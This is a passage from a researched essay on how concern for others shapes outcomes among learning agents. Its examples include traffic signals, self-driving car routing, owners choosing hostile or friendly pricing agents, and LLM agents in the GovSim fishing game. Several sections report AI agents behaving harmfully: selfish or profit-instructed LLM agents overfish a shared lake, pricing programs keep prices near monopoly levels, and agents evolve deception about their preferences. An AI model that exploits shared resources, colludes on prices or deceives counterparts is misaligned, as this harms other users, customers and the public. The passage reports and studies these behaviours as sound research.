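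Zhao and Li explain the small differences by noting that a signal's own queue depends largely on its own choices. Managing its junction badly lowers its own reward, so a signal can learn most of what it needs from a selfish reward. Concern for others made a large difference in a game they built, because there the harm fell entirely on others. Twenty agents stood in a ring, and each could take a tempting action that harmed only the two agents after it. Agents that learned only from their own rewards ended with a total of −159, while agents that also counted at least their nearest neighbours' rewards reached +158.

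Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *CoordLight*, built concern for neighbours into the reward. Each signal loses a point for every vehicle queuing on the roads into or out of its junction. The roads out of one junction lead into the next, so each signal gives its neighbours' queues on those shared roads the same weight as its own. The researchers compared CoordLight with older methods on simulated road networks, using traffic recorded by cameras. The strongest of the older methods in most of the tests was SocialLight, in which signals estimate what they contribute to traffic in their neighbourhood.

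| Average travel time (seconds) | Fixed timings | Max-pressure | SocialLight | CoordLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, 12 junctions, heaviest traffic | 346 | 274 | 218 | 199 |
| Hangzhou, 16 junctions, heavier traffic | 359 | 349 | 289 | 251 |
| New York, 196 junctions, lighter traffic | 1,507 | 1,180 | 772 | 748 |
| New York, 196 junctions, heavier traffic | 1,660 | 1,536 | 1,107 | 1,039 |

Halving travel times in New York is a far larger gain than any in the Manhattan grid's three local versions, but not all of it comes from concern for neighbours. CoordLight's signals also receive better information about approaching vehicles and learn which neighbours matter most at a given moment. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate controller for each traffic record and tested it on the same record. This gives learning an advantage over fixed rules that it might not fully have on real streets,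 where traffic changes from day to day.

### Signals on real streets

Measured gains from working systems are smaller. The largest field result in the max-pressure review comes from a related method that engineers installed at seven intersections in India and Indonesia in 2020. The method used crowdsourced delay data, and the greatest reductions in delay on approach roads ranged from 12% to 30%. Large, long-term field trials remain scarce, according to the review.

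*Coping with Large Traffic Volumes in Schedule-Driven Traffic Signal Control* (2019) reports a test at 23 intersections during the evening rush hour. Engineers ran an existing adaptive system for three weekdays in July 2016 and an improved version for three weekdays the following week. Average queues were 15% shorter in the second week. The older system was a demanding baseline because it already responded to traffic, but with only three days of data for each system, ordinary variation between weeks could have affected the result.

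Google's Green Light, the most widespread AI scheme among these, leaves people in charge. It uses driving data from Google Maps to recommend new signal timings, which city engineers can put in place within minutes. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) says it was live in 18 cities. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* reports that Vancouver began a pilot in July 2026 that will run until the end of 2027.

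The changes can be as small as those in Boston, where engineers kept one light green for seven seconds longer and another nearby for three seconds longer. A city official told Axios that traffic fell by an average of 13.5% across the 114 intersections the city had updated (*One fix for Boston traffic jams?*, 2025). That figure comes from a partner in the project, and less traffic at chosen intersections does not necessarily mean less delay across the city.

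All these systems help a city run its own signals, so they show what better information and coordination can achieve. They don't test whether a controller should give weight to anyone else's traffic.

### Six objectives for self-driving cars

Choosing a route is closer to a social dilemma, because most of the delay a driver causes falls on others. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary, each with three possible routes. After 1,000 simulated days, 377 of the drivers switched to self-driving cars that learned their routes by deep Q-learning, the method DeepMind used in 2017. The remaining human drivers kept their old habits for the next 3,000 days and then adapted as well.

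The researchers gave the cars one of six objectives in each experiment. The table shows how much shorter (+) or longer (−) trips became.

| Objective | What each car tried to do | Self-driving cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Cut its own time | +4.57% | −0.70% | +0.96% |
| Competitive | Cut its own time and, at half the weight, lengthen humans' average | +4.59% | −0.75% | +0.93% |
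| Collaborative | Cut its own time and self-driving cars' average | +4.28% | −0.71% | +0.86% |
| Social | Cut its own time and everyone's average | +4.21% | −0.66% | +0.87% |
| Altruistic | Cut everyone's average | −23.06% | +0.27% | −7.06% |
| Malicious | Lengthen humans' average | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

Selfish cars gained by filling the fastest routes, and some human drivers moved to slower ones. Human drivers' trips got longer on average, but the effect depended on their destination, and some trips got shorter.

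The first four objectives produced almost the same traffic, probably because all four made the cars nearly selfish, not because social motives hardly matter. A social car gives half its weight to its own time and half to an average over all the traffic in a ten-minute window. With 1,200 drivers in an hour, that window contains about 200 drivers, so each counts for about a 200th as much as the car itself, a concern weight of about 0.005. The car would accept one extra second only if it saved other drivers about 200 seconds in total. The collaborative and competitive cars had similarly tiny weights towards any one driver.

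The altruistic cars had a concern weight of 1, because they counted their own time no more than anyone else's. Their average trip became 23% longer, and traffic as a whole slowed by 7%. They were trying to reduce everyone's average time and would have done better by copying the selfish cars, so the problem was in finding good routes. Akman and colleagues observe that the altruistic cars' rewards improved least steadily during training, and suggest that the behaviour may have been hard to achieve in their setting. One car's choice barely changes an average over 200 drivers, so these cars faced much the same difficulty as the signals that learned from all 196 junctions.

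### Counting the delay a car causes

A better-designed reward tells each car what difference its own presence makes. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, used

reward = − own travel time − β × extra travel time the car causes others.

To find the second quantity, they simulated the day again without the car, kept every other vehicle's route and departure time the same, and added up the changes in everyone else's travel time. Here β is the concern weight *w*.

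The main experiment used the road network of Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035 vehicles and four possible routes for each. Human drivers learned their routes over 300 simulated days. Then 40% of them, about 414, switched to self-driving cars, which trained for 10,000 days while the remaining humans kept their habits. After training stopped, the researchers measured travel times over another 100 days and compared them with the times before the switch. The table uses the same signs as the last one and gives the standard deviation between repeated experiments. The values for 0.2 are calculated from the rounded changes that Psarou and colleagues report.

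| Concern weight | Human drivers | Self-driving cars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.66% ± 0.19 | +3.74% ± 0.75 | +0.50% ± 0.41 |
| 0.1 | −1.06% ± 0.17 | +3.79% ± 0.71 | +0.88% ± 0.39 |
| 0.2 | about −1.0% | about +2.5% | about +0.4% |

Selfish cars made human drivers' trips 1.66% longer. Giving concern for others a weight of 0.1 cut that increase to 1.06%, and the change was about three times as large as the spread between experiments. The cars seem to have lost nothing measurable. Psarou and colleagues say the cars were better off, but the difference between 3.74% and 3.79% is well within the noise. Nearly all of the improvement in the overall average came from human drivers.

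On a 30-minute commute, selfish cars would add about 30 seconds and slightly considerate ones about 19. These delays are small for one person, but they recur every day across a city.

With a weight of 0.2, human drivers gained only another tenth of a percentage point, while the self-driving cars lost more than a point and the overall benefit disappeared. A weight of 0.5 made both the self-driving cars' trips and the overall average worse. A simulation of the French town of Provins with 523 vehicles showed a similar pattern, in which a weight of 0.1 helped and a weight of 1 was too much.

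### Why the best weight was so low

In theory the best weight is 1, as in Pigou's example, and the reward used in Ingolstadt leads to the same answer. A car's route doesn't affect how long others would take if that car stayed at home. At β = 1, the car's reward is therefore minus everyone's total travel time, plus a number the car cannot affect. All the self-driving cars then share the city's goal of minimizing total travel time.

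In the mixed traffic that Brown studied, selfish drivers respond to the space that altruists leave. This cannot explain the poor results in Ingolstadt and Provins, where the human drivers had fixed habits and could not respond. Cars with a weight of 1 could have used the same routes as cars with a weight of 0.1, and would have scored better on their own objective if they had.

The cars most likely failed to find those routes. A car's own travel time is a fairly clear signal, but the delay it causes is a sum of small changes across hundreds of other trips. In a detailed simulation, removing one car can change who reaches a junction first, which affects many drivers by chance. The larger the weight, the more these chance effects would dominate the reward. The cars may also have settled into a poor Nash equilibrium when a better one existed. Both explanations are inferences, since Psarou and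 colleagues report the decline without testing its cause.

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, shows how much problems with learning alone can harm traffic. It describes a simulation of 22 drivers who chose between a short road and a slightly longer one that had priority where the two met. Trips were quickest when everyone took the short road, and nobody could then gain by switching, so selfish and public interests agreed. The simulated human drivers settled on that outcome, with an average trip of 53 seconds.

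A single self-driving car learned to do the same. When ten cars learned at once, each kept changing the conditions the others were learning from. Five of the seven learning methods never settled, even after thousands of simulated days, and the average trip for all drivers rose to between 67 and 72 seconds. The two successful methods needed so many days of practice that the researchers warn against letting cars learn on real roads.

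Concern for others helped here by speeding up learning. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used the same kind of two-road network but made each car's reward also account for the delay it caused. With a method based on Q-learning, the cars' average trip fell from 64 seconds to 59, and human drivers' fell from 70 to 52. The change left the best routes the same, but the cars found them sooner, some within about 100 days. This resembles the early warning that dislike of inequality gave the agents in DeepMind's Harvest game.

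Very heavy weights did no harm in the two-road network. There, unlike in Ingolstadt, the researchers had capped how much any one driver's delay could add to the reward, so a few extreme values could not dominate it. This is consistent with noise being the problem in Ingolstadt, although the two-road network, with 22 drivers, is also much easier to learn.

The same study tried the method on the roads of Saint-Arnoult with 111 drivers, ten of them in self-driving cars. Six of the ten cars had shorter trips when they took into account the delay they caused everyone. One of those six improved by 0.03 seconds, and another by 7 seconds, which is about as much as the whole group gained. Total travel time for all 111 drivers fell by 5 seconds out of more than 27,000. These results are weak evidence that a self-driving car shortens its own trip by taking others' delay into account.

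### Who pays for consideration

An average over all self-driving cars can hide losses to some of them. The Ingolstadt study looked for such losses by making only some of the cars considerate, with a weight of 0.1, and leaving the rest selfish. It ranked the cars by influence, meaning how much a car's choice of route changed everyone's total travel time.

| Considerate cars | Their own change | Selfish cars' change | Human drivers' change |
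|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +3.74% | −1.66% |
| Random 10% | +3.45% | +3.78% | −1.60% |
| Most influential 10% | −0.18% | +4.21% | −1.50% |
| Most influential 40% | +3.30% | +4.10% | −1.25% |
| Most influential 50% | +3.51% | +4.05% | −1.17% |
| All | +3.79% | – | −1.06% |

When only the most influential tenth, about 41 cars, were considerate, their trips became 0.18% longer than before they switched to self-driving, while the selfish cars' trips became 4.21% shorter. When the considerate tenth was chosen at random, the difference between the two groups was only a third of a percentage point, which is within the noise. Considerate cars therefore seem to be at the greatest disadvantage when their consideration helps most.

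The gap of more than four points probably overstates how much the considerate cars gave up. Influential cars may have had less to gain from self-driving anyway, and Psarou and colleagues do not report how those cars fared when all the cars were selfish. Such a difference between the groups would help explain why the selfish cars gained 4.21% here, compared with 3.74% for all the cars when none was considerate. It would be surprising if the 41 considerate cars had helped the other self-driving cars by half a percentage point while helping human drivers by only 0.16.

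Selecting only the most influential cars saves computing. Measuring the delay caused by each of the 414 cars took about 4.1 million extra simulations over the training period. Doing so for the most influential 40% took about 2.5 million, including the runs needed to identify them, and kept roughly two thirds of the benefit to human drivers. A city could do this only in simulation, because it can't rerun the same real traffic with one car removed.

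### Manners at a merge

Drivers also affect one another within seconds, for example when one decides whether to let another into a lane. Psychologists describe how people weigh such choices by their social value orientation, an angle φ in the formula

utility = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × other's payoff.

The concern weight is then tan φ, so a driver with an angle of 0° is selfish, one at 45° gives both people equal weight, and one with a negative angle is hostile. If letting a car in delays a driver by 2 seconds and saves the other driver 5 seconds, the first driver gives way when tan φ is above 0.4, or φ is above about 22°.

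Designers can set this angle for a self-driving car to determine how considerately it drives. They can also have the car estimate other drivers' angles from how they brake or close a gap, to predict who will let it in. Making these estimates requires no concern for others, and a car that drives aggressively could use them to pick out the most polite drivers. But if a car has a large fixed angle, people who learn that it always gives way can cut in front of it whenever they like.

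### Roads with more than one owner

Simulated traffic is simpler than real traffic. Psarou, Akman and colleagues point out that their simulator leaves out rare events such as accidents, and that their drivers make the same trip at the same time every day. Real drivers change their plans and can choose among far more routes than the two to four in these experiments.

Human drivers also react to what self-driving cars do. When the researchers let human drivers in the two-road network keep adapting, one of the two successful learning methods raised those drivers' average trip from 51 seconds to 78. The human drivers in Ingolstadt had fixed habits during and after the cars' training. If they could have moved onto roads that considerate cars had left, some of the benefit might have disappeared or gone to different people.

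The largest gap in these experiments is that, in each one, a single team of researchers chose the reward for every signal or self-driving car. Several companies will run fleets on real streets, and each will choose the reward for its own cars.

A company that owns many of the cars on a road has a selfish reason to limit the congestion they cause. Suppose it owns 30% of the vehicles on a congested road and minimises its fleet's total travel time. About 30% of the delay that each of its cars causes falls on its own vehicles, so it routes them roughly as if it had a concern weight of 0.3 for traffic in general. It still gives its rivals no weight, and could give them negative weight if it wins customers when their taxis are late. The malicious cars in Csömör made their own trips 36% longer to make human drivers' trips 5% longer, which suggests that a company using routing alone for sabotage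 would slow its own cars much more than its rivals'. It would be more likely to try methods that delay its own cars less, such as occupying a rival's pick-up spots.

Selfish control may also cause problems between neighbouring cities. Nearly selfish signals did well in the 196-junction grid because a badly managed queue stayed where the signal could detect it. A signal on a city boundary, however, can release its queue into the next city and be rewarded for doing so. That situation is closer to the ring of 20 agents, where selfish learning failed badly. Researchers could test this by dividing the same grid between two owners, rewarding each for its own half, and measuring the queues along the border.

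## Whether owners would choose considerate agents

Owners who want only profit won't necessarily choose selfish agents. A company that makes its cars considerate may be at a disadvantage to rivals that don't, but an agent's objective also affects how rivals' agents behave, so an owner may earn more by giving its agent an objective other than profit. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers analysed it in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, showed that when managers know one another's incentives, owners will almost never tell them simply to maximise profit. Their managers were people paid partly on sales, but the argument applies at least as well to programs, whose objectives owners can set directly.

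### How a hostile agent earns more

In the market from the fifth view, two sellers make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Seller B has an ordinary agent, with a concern weight of 0. Seller A's owner can give A's agent any concern weight towards B.

| Weight of A's agent | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
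| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.5 | 23.0 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| −1/3 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| −1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| −2 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 17.3 | 5.8 |

A's owner does best with a weight of −1. This agent maximises A's profit minus B's, and its best output is 6 units whatever B does. B's agent then earns *q* × (6 − *q*) from making *q* units, so it makes 3. A's owner benefits because the hostility makes B's agent cut its output from 4 units to 3, not because B earns less.

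Concern has the opposite effect. A fully considerate agent tries to maximise the sellers' joint profit, which requires a total output of 6. If it makes anything, B's agent adds enough to push the total above 6. So it makes nothing and leaves B with a monopoly.

This assumes that B's agent knows the objective of A's agent. If B's agent didn't know this and kept making 4 units, A's hostile agent would sell 6 units at a price of 2 and earn only 12. B also has reason to doubt any announcement of that objective. If B believed the announcement and made 3 units, A's owner could secretly switch to an ordinary agent, make 4.5 units and earn 20.25. Fershtman and Judd defend their assumption by arguing that managers' contracts last long enough for rivals to learn them. That defence is weaker for software, because an owner can change a program's objective overnight.

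B's owner can also choose a hostile agent. If both owners choose −1, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. A weight of −1/3 is the only one that is a best reply to itself. If both choose it, each seller makes 4.5 units, the price is 3 and each earns 13.5. With two ordinary agents, each would earn 16. But if one owner keeps an ordinary agent, the other can earn 17.3 by switching to −1/3, which leaves the first with 13.0. The owners therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose agents. Buyers gain when both choose −1/3, because their surplus rises from 32 to 40.5.

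Identical products also allow equilibria with unequal weights, such as −1 and 0, but the price is 3 in all of them. In *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, Miller and Pazgal (2001) let owners choose a weight on the rival's profit when products differ. Their formula gives both owners the same weight, which approaches −1/3 as the products become identical. Fershtman and Judd found that the incentive to distort managers' goals disappears as the number of sellers grows.

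### When owners prefer friendly agents

The result reverses when sellers set prices for products that differ. Suppose each seller's sales are 12 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and production is again free. An ordinary agent's best price is 6 plus a quarter of its rival's price, so two ordinary agents charge 8 and earn 64 each.

An agent with a weight of 1/3 competes less hard for its rival's customers, so it charges more. The rival's agent responds by raising its own price, which sends some customers back. Against an ordinary rival, the friendly agent earns its owner about 64.3, slightly more than an ordinary agent would, while the rival's profit rises to 66.9. If both owners choose a weight of 1/3, neither wants to change it. Their agents each charge 9 and earn 67.5, so buyers pay more than they would with ordinary agents.

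If the agents in this market set quantities instead of prices, the price with ordinary agents would be 9.6. Owners would choose a mildly hostile weight of −0.2, and the price would again be 9. Miller and Pazgal proved that when owners choose the weights, the two kinds of competition lead to the same prices if demand is linear and each unit costs the same to make, so buyers can pay the same price to friendly agents that set prices as to hostile agents that set quantities.

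In general, an owner will favour whichever disposition makes rivals' agents respond in ways that help the owner. Owners will choose hostile agents if rivals retreat from aggression, and friendly ones if rivals match restraint with restraint. Fershtman and Judd warn that rewarding a manager for a competitor's profits might be illegal, because it so clearly helps firms collude. A positive weight on a rival's profit in a pricing program's code would look much the same to an investigator.

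Owners can soften competition without any such weight. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast their pricing programs learn. Both programs gradually shift from a high price to a low one and always end there. In one example, charging the low price gains 1 point against a high-price rival and avoids a loss of 2 against a low-price rival. A program that cuts its price quickly therefore makes its rival's program cut faster too. With the rival's learning speed fixed at 1, the owner did best with a speed of about 0.91.

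When undercutting gains more against a high-price rival, the effect reverses, and both owners want the fastest program they can get. Proof that a program will eventually charge competitive prices is therefore not enough to protect buyers, because its owner may profit if it takes a long time to do so.

### Vehicle fleets, signals, pricing and trading

Competition for road space can work exactly like the first market. Suppose two companies each own half the vehicles on Pigou's two roads. The long road always takes 60 minutes, and the short road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of traffic on it. The number of vehicles a company sends down the short road corresponds to its output, and the minutes each of those vehicles saves correspond to the price.

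| Weight of fleet A | Weight of fleet B | A's average trip (minutes) | B's average trip | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| −1 | 0 | 45.0 | 52.5 | 48.8 |
| −1/3 | −1/3 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 |

A hostile fleet sends every vehicle down the short road, and its rival moves half of its vehicles to the long one. When both owners choose −1/3, both fleets' trips take longer than with ordinary agents. Buyers gained from the owners' rivalry in the product market, but here there are no buyers. The last row shows that a fleet that is considerate alone bears the whole burden, as in the earlier mix of considerate and selfish drivers.

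How well real AI managers fit these models is a matter of judgement. Shops that set prices for differing products seem closest to the second market, so their owners have reason to prefer agents that are gentle with rivals, which harms customers. Traders choose how much to buy or sell, which resembles the first market and would favour aggressive agents. However, many trades are anonymous, and rivals can't respond to an objective they can't detect, so in those trades the owner does best with a purely selfish agent.

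Neighbouring cities that run traffic signals seem the most likely owners to choose considerate agents. Each city's residents drive in the other, so even a city that serves only its own voters has some reason to consider delays across the boundary. A run of green lights across the boundary also works only if both cities coordinate their signals, which favours restraint on both sides. A city could still be tempted to push its queues over the boundary at places where most of the waiting drivers live elsewhere.

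### Which preferences survive

Owners may copy whichever agents earn the most, without working any of this out. Preferences would then spread much as traits do in evolution. Agents act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences become more common.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) summarises two earlier results for agents that meet at random. Eddie Dekel and colleagues found in 2007 that when agents can see one another's preferences, only efficient outcomes (those with the highest joint payoff) survive. When agents can't see one another's preferences, self-interested behaviour survives.

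The first result differs from the one in the two-seller market because the owners in that market could choose only a single number. Visible objectives led both of them to a weight that cost them money. With a wider range of preferences, newcomers can treat existing agents as everyone else does while cooperating better among themselves, so they can invade an inefficient population.

The second result assumes that agents of a given kind are no more likely than others to meet that kind. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2013 that if they are more likely to, evolution favours agents that give some weight to what would happen if the other agent did the same as them. The favoured weight equals the degree to which agents tend to meet their own kind. In the traffic game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose an agent gives this hypothetical outcome a weight of *k* and its actual payoff a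 weight of 1 − *k*. Against a cooperator, holding back is worth 3 and releasing is worth 5 − 4*k*, so the agent cooperates if *k* exceeds 0.5.

Wang and Wu let agents choose their partners. They found that for any fixed concern weight between 0 and 1, there is some game in which agents with that weight fall behind. Selfish agents can get stuck in outcomes that are bad for both partners, while agents that care only about the joint payoff may accept a very poor share of it. Two kinds of agent avoid these problems:

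- One puts efficiency first and then maximises its own payoff among the efficient outcomes.
- The other values only its dealings with its own kind, and maximises the joint payoff in those.

Only the second kind keeps its advantage when agents cannot see one another's preferences. This result is uncomfortable for supporters of the second view, because "efficient" here refers only to outcomes for the two partners. Sellers with such preferences would form a cartel, and vehicles with them might make way only for vehicles running the same software.

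Agents may also learn to disguise what they want. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) lets the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences and still finds that in general only efficient outcomes are stable.

Language models provide a rough test of such selection. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for prisoner's dilemmas of 1,000 rounds. In simulated populations of 12 agents, the strategies that earned more tended to spread until one attitude took over. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperation was the most common winner for 10 of 12 combinations of model and instructions, and neutrality was narrowly the most common for the other two.

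Aggression did better when it started with eight of the 12 agents and one move in ten went wrong at random. It then took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the roughly 67% expected by chance for a group that starts with two thirds of the agents. Errors therefore mostly removed the advantage of cooperating and did not give aggression a strong one. Without errors, aggression took over less often than chance would predict in every case.

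These agents had long relationships, which many AI managers lack. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to a market for agents. It simulates 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude for their assistant, then imitate more successful users. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, newer models worsened outcomes for the whole group there. The larger population and different selection process may explain the contrast, but no experiment has yet separated their effects.

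### When many owners rent the same agent

An owner may choose a supplier and let it set the agent's objective. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses suppliers that each try to get the best average result for their own clients. In its prisoner's dilemma, one supplier advises 90% of clients and another advises 10%. If the payoffs are minutes of delay, two clients lose 2 minutes each when both cooperate and 4 each when both defect. When only one defects, the cooperator loses 5 minutes and the defector loses none.

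The large supplier tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet one another. The small supplier's clients mostly meet those cooperators, so it tells its clients to defect. The large supplier's clients lose 2.3 minutes on average, and the small supplier's lose 0.4 minutes.

A supplier with most of the market therefore has a selfish reason to provide cooperative agents, but its clients have a reason to leave. But Shaki and colleagues proved that when dealings are repeated, sufficiently patient suppliers can sustain cooperation even if no client knows who advised its opponent. The larger supplier's clients also do better in a game that rewards whoever matches the majority.

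### Choosing whom to deal with

An owner has a stronger reason to install a cooperative agent if others can avoid uncooperative ones. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with selfish Q-learners. Each agent saw everyone's last move and picked a partner, which could not refuse. The two then played one round of a prisoner's dilemma.

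At first, the agents all learned to defect. They then learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, and exploited them. Cooperators were therefore chosen more often, which gave them more chances to earn and to learn to retaliate. After about 15,000 episodes, most agents cooperated and behaved much like tit-for-tat. Agents paired at random kept defecting.

Partner choice has limits, however. The two-round condition of Russell and colleagues depends on the variance in cooperation rates. This variance is at most one quarter, so the benefit of cooperation must be more than eight times its cost to meet the condition. Longer episodes relax the condition, but cooperation never becomes complete in the model's average behaviour.

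Agents can also be too choosy about their partners. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues found that most populations evolved almost full cooperation. But some ended with every agent isolated when agents tolerated few defections or lost little by being alone. On the road, agents often can't choose their partners. A taxi company can choose its charging network, but its cars have to deal with whichever other cars they meet at a junction.

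In a negotiation, either side can leave without a deal. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a contest in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. In negotiations over several issues, they earned fewer points per deal but more points overall, because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal.

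The researchers measured warmth by how strongly the instructions emphasised friendliness and empathy. An agent that is warm in this sense can still aim only at its owner's gain, so the result is clearer evidence for choosing polite agents than for choosing agents that value the other side's outcome.

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, but they may reward a machine more for being fair than for being generous. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* compared agents with selfish, cooperative and fair personas in an experiment with 1,152 participants, and only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as humans did. An owner whose agent deals mainly with the public therefore has a commercial reason to make it fair.

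Owners don't always choose selfishly, either. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups facing a shared risk cooperated more and succeeded more often when members let an artificial agent play for them. Participants had wrongly expected such agents to contribute less than people. But *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites other experiments which found that delegation makes dishonesty easier, because a machine may carry out instructions that a human would refuse.

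### Changing what owners want

When a city buys signal controllers, it is the owner, and its contract can tie the supplier's pay to delay across the whole network. The city has less control over private fleets, though it could make permits conditional on how their vehicles affect other traffic.

A common standard could resolve the owners' dilemma, but whether it would help or harm the public depends on the setting. On the two roads, replacing agents that have a weight of −1/3 with ordinary agents would cut the average trip from 48.8 minutes to 46.7, and giving both fleets a weight of 1 would cut it to 45. In the first product market, the first change would raise the price from 3 to 4, and the second would raise it to 6.

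Standards could also govern how programs learn. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites evidence that programs can keep prices close to the monopoly level if they learn only from the prices they charge, but set competitive prices if they also work out what other prices would have earned. It also finds that high prices can become permanent without programs punishing price cuts, so an investigator who cuts a price and watches for retaliation could miss them. When an outside vendor supplies software to several competitors, it makes these design choices for all of them, and a standard aimed at individual sellers may not reach the vendor.

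The California law and the RealPage settlement described under the fifth view do not tell an owner what its agent should maximise.

Liability makes an owner pay for the harm its agent does. Suppose each fleet on the two roads had to pay the city for all the delay it caused the other fleet. Half of all traffic would then take the short road, which is the best split. An owner could still gain from a reputation for aggression, but only by taking a larger share of the space on that road, and the average trip across all traffic would stay at 45 minutes. Harm would be difficult to prove, because a claimant would have to show how much of a jam one company caused.

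Publicly disclosing an agent's objective can backfire. In both product markets, an owner gains from an unusual objective only if rivals know about it. Publishing objectives would help make road fleets' aggression and shops' restraint towards rivals credible. Disclosing them only to a regulator would avoid this. Publishing them would be more useful where others can refuse to deal with a bad agent and the cooperation doesn't harm outsiders.

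Even an accurate disclosure may reveal little. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) showed that users of learning agents generally have an incentive to give their own agents false information about what they want. For example, a bidding program might maximise its user's stated interests when the user has understated what a purchase is worth. An inspector would therefore have to check both the agent's code and what the owner told the agent.

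## How language models behave when they share a resource

The learning programs of 2017 started with no tendencies and learned their behaviour from the rewards their designers chose. A language model already has tendencies when an owner rents it, which come from human writing and its developer's later training. The owner's instructions may not override these tendencies, and when many owners rent the same model, their AI managers all share them.

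In 2023, researchers at the University of Mannheim had OpenAI's GPT play a prisoner's dilemma with people, in which one player moved first and the other responded. According to The Next Web's *A prisoner's dilemma shows AI's path to human cooperation* (2023), GPT cooperated more than people do and overestimated how often they would cooperate. Kevin Bauer, who led the study, suggested that such models could route cars to benefit all traffic and help households share solar power. Researchers have since tested models in games closer to those uses, where several agents draw on one supply and can ruin it.

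### Five fishers and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced the best-known of these games, GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same language model, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The simulation carries out all the catches at once and announces who took what.
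3. The agents discuss the results in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.

The game lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5 tons, which ends the fishing for good. If five agents each take 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons double to 100 each time, so each agent can catch 120 tons over the year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake and catch nothing more.

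Even a selfish agent has good reason not to empty the lake, but it may gain from less severe overfishing. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10 each. The remaining 40 tons grow to 80, and the lake recovers fully if all five agents take 6 tons each the next month. If they each take 10 tons a month after that, the first agent ends the year with 126 tons and the others with 116 each. Compared with everyone taking 10 tons every month, the first agent gains 6 tons and the others lose 16 in total, so concern alone would stop it only if its concern weight were above 6/16, or about 0.38.

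Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three settings with the same arithmetic: the lake, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. They worded the instructions to favour neither cooperation nor greed.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
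| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Conversation helped the agents avoid overusing the shared resource. When the researchers removed the discussions for the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level.

The researchers also tried a version of the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would fall next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups with this sentence survived four months longer on average. The result doesn't isolate the effect of moral reasoning, because the sentence also gave the agents a limit they would otherwise have had to calculate.

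Many of the models seem to have been bad at that calculation. When researchers asked them how much to take, without any group discussion, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on such questions also survived much longer in the game. Much of the overfishing may therefore have come from poor foresight, which greater concern for others would not have fixed.

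Groups did worse when the researchers deliberately added a selfish agent. They let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch nearly halved. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

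### Copies, mixed groups and a change of story

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the lake game in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and found the same pattern of success and failure. DeepSeek-V3, which the original study had not tested, caught 119.4 of a possible 120 tons per agent. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. With the added sentence about everyone's catch, the same model caught the full 120 tons.

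The researchers then mixed the two models.

| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | All | 12.0 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | All | 12.0 |
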